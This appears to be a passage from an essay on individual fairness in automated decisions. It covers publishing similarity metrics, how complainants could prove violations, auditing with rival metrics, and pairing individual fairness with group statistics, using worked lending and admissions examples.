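Whoever sets the metric, critics need to see it. Nguyen and colleagues point to a similar requirement in Section 1320.35 of California's Penal Code, which makes agencies publish the items and weights in the tools they use to assess defendants before trial, along with statistics about different groups. These disclosures show how a tool scores people, but not which people ought to count as alike.

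A published metric is more useful if it comes with a reason for each feature and weight. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* gives such a reason for including age. In *In re Mitchell P.* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed juvenile courts to rely on an accomplice's uncorroborated testimony, which the state's adult criminal courts may not do. Two people who did the same thing, one just before turning 18 and the other just after, could therefore end up with different records. A metric based only on criminal history might place them far apart and miss an unfair gap in their risk scores.

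Once someone states this reason, a critic can check which adjustments it supports. It supports an adjustment for people whose records date from around the age of 18, but placing a 30-year-old far from a 50-year-old would need a separate reason.

Companies may object that publishing the metric would reveal trade secrets. Nguyen and colleagues discuss *Flores v. Stanford*, a New York parole case in which the company behind COMPAS cited trade secrecy in resisting disclosure of information about the tool. The objection is weaker against publishing a metric than against publishing a model. In Dwork and colleagues' framework, two lenders can share a public metric and keep their loss functions private, so a competitor would learn which borrowers count as alike but not which ones a lender wants. The objection is stronger if the metric is itself a commercial product, as a credit score is.

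Publishing the metric also helps applicants game it. Suppose an admissions metric adds 0.2 to the distance between two applicants if only one of them has done voluntary work. A student can remove that 0.2 by spending an afternoon at a food bank, and the university must then treat her like students who have volunteered for years. Counting hours would make this harder. Some features don't have this problem, because a student who wants to look as if she has studied chemistry will probably have to study it.

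### What a complainant needs

Ben-David and colleagues argue that a complainant should be able to prove any failure of individual fairness with a finite number of files and decisions, without statistics about the whole population. They hope such evidence could be used in legal proceedings or to help people change a decision. The Lipschitz condition meets this requirement because a single pair of files can prove a breach.

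A violation may be hard to prove in practice. Suppose a lender turns Leila down and lends to Marcus, who is 0.05 from her under the published metric. If the lender draws its decisions at random, as the framework assumes, these outcomes don't prove a violation, because both applicants may have had an 80% chance of a loan and Leila may have been unlucky. She needs to know both applicants' chances. If hers was 50% and Marcus's was 80%, the gap of 0.30 is six times the limit of 0.05. A lender that uses a firm cut-off gives everyone a chance of either 0 or 1, so the outcomes alone would be enough to prove a violation.

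Leila also has to find Marcus. Applicants rarely see one another's files, and Marcus may not want a stranger to read his. The lender, or preferably an auditor, could compare Leila with every other applicant and tell her only the size of the largest breach. With 1,000 applicants, this takes 999 comparisons, which a computer can make almost instantly. Leila would have to trust the auditor's report, because she could not check the evidence herself.

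European law may offer a way around the privacy problem. Weerts and colleagues note that a claimant with no real comparator may construct a hypothetical one. A court can only guess how an employer would have treated an imaginary person, but an auditor can test exactly how an automated system would. Leila could ask the auditor to change the postcode in her own file and run the system again. If her chance rises from 50% to 80% and the metric gives the postcode a weight of 0.1, she has her proof without needing anyone else's data.

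This would not strictly prove a breach of the original definition, because Dwork and colleagues assume that the condition applies only to the real people in the system, and the altered Leila does not exist. Anyone who adopts individual fairness as a legal standard should probably extend it to altered files like hers.

Under European law, according to Weerts and colleagues, a claimant first needs enough evidence to establish a presumption of discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that none occurred. If the burden of proof for metrics were divided similarly, Leila would have to produce one pair of applicants with a small distance between them and a large difference in treatment. The lender, which has the files and the system, would then have to explain the difference.

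Some complaints are about the metric itself. Binns describes an employer that adjusts its hiring model because the model favours men. A man who is then not invited to interview complains that the employer invited women with very similar qualifications. If the employer's own metric places him close to those women, the employer has broken its rule of treating similar people alike, and an auditor can show this by arithmetic. But if the metric adjusts for the disadvantages that women face, it may place him far from them, and then he is really objecting to the adjustment.

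An auditor cannot resolve that second complaint, so it has to go to whoever can revise the metric. Revising it for the man would also affect other people, because changing one weight alters the distances between thousands of pairs. It would be fairer to hear from some of those people first, and to apply the new metric only to later decisions. A formal appeal against a similarity metric is still only an idea, although many organisations let people appeal against a decision.

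A regulator that receives many complaints may have to choose between systems that are all somewhat unfair. Ben-David and colleagues propose ways to compare such systems and to measure how the harm is spread across subgroups, while keeping the evidence about each individual. If most of the pairs that breach the condition involve applicants from one town, the regulator can see the pattern and each applicant can still bring her own case.

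### Outside data and rival metrics

Dwork and colleagues point out that an auditor can test a system with information the system never had. Suppose Omar and Paula have the same credit history, except that Omar missed a payment. The auditor learns that he was in hospital at the time, and under the metric a payment missed for this reason counts as made. Omar and Paula are then at distance 0, so the lender breaks the rule by giving him a chance of a loan 25 percentage points below hers.

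The lender may find this breach difficult to correct. Its system can't distinguish Omar from someone who forgot to pay, so the lender can treat Omar like Paula only by ignoring missed payments or asking why they happened. If it asks, it will hold medical information about its customers, and some of them may prefer unfair treatment to disclosing that information. A compromise is to let an independent auditor ask a sample of applicants why they missed payments, without sharing their answers with the lender. This would show how often the problem occurs, though it would not help applicants outside the sample.

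People who cannot agree on a metric can still test a system under several. In this invented example, a lender, a regulator and a civil rights group each propose a metric, and an auditor applies all three to the same decisions.

| Difference between two applicants | Gap in their chances | Lender's distance | Regulator's distance | Civil rights group's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
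| A career break | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Income | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The gap for the career break exceeds all three distances, so the lender has to correct it even by its own standard. Nobody objects to the gap for income. The three parties disagree only about the postcode, so they can argue about that instead of the whole metric.

Parties could manipulate this kind of test through their choice of metrics. If the lender could add another metric that sets every distance to 1, no pair would fail under all of them. A critic could add one that sets every distance to 0, and hardly any pair would pass under all of them. Limiting each party to one metric and requiring it to publish the reasons for its choice would help. The lender would also have to accept that its rivals could see the test results, which is probably why the idea is more common in theory than in practice.

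### Group statistics as a second check

Binns describes one method for enforcing individual and group fairness at once, published in 2013 by Richard Zemel and colleagues, including Dwork. It maps people to a small number of "prototypes", or typical applicants, according to their features, and treats people who share a prototype as roughly similar. For group fairness, it requires that a person's chance of being mapped to any prototype not depend on whether they belong to a protected group.

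Suppose there are two prototypes, and 40% of each group maps to the stronger one. The university gives applicants who map to the stronger prototype a 90% chance of admission and the others a 20% chance. Each group's acceptance rate is then 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20%, or 48%. Any other rule based only on the prototypes would also give the groups equal rates.

With this method, a policymaker does not have to define a distance for every pair of people, but the designer's choices still affect who counts as alike. The prototypes depend on the features and on how the designer balances fairness against accuracy. The method also requires both groups to have the same distribution over prototypes, which treats the groups as equal in whatever the prototypes represent.

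Fleisher recommends pairing for a different reason, which is that two kinds of test are more likely to catch a bias than one. Using group statistics this way avoids much of the conflict between the requirements, because an auditor who finds a gap between two groups can recheck the distances without having to conclude that the system is unfair. This fits Fleisher's later view of fairness criteria as evidence.

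An auditor can carry out one such check before the system makes any decisions. The gap between two groups' acceptance rates cannot exceed the Earthmover distance between them, so the auditor can use that distance to work out how much inequality a proposed metric would permit. Suppose 70% of group A and 20% of group B live in a neighbourhood that the lender rates as completely different from the rest of the city, and the groups are otherwise alike. Making the groups match would mean moving half of A's members out of the neighbourhood. If postcode has a weight of 0.4, each move covers a distance of 0.4 and the Earthmover distance is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. The metric would then let the lender accept A at a rate 20 percentage points below B's. With a weight of 0.1, the limit is five points.

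A regulator could demand this figure from anyone who proposes a metric, which would make it harder for a lender to present a weight of 0.4 as a technical detail. The calculation requires knowing who belongs to which group. American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, with exceptions such as mortgages, so an auditor would often have to estimate it from names and addresses. The estimates will be wrong for some people, and these errors could make the gap look smaller or larger than it is.
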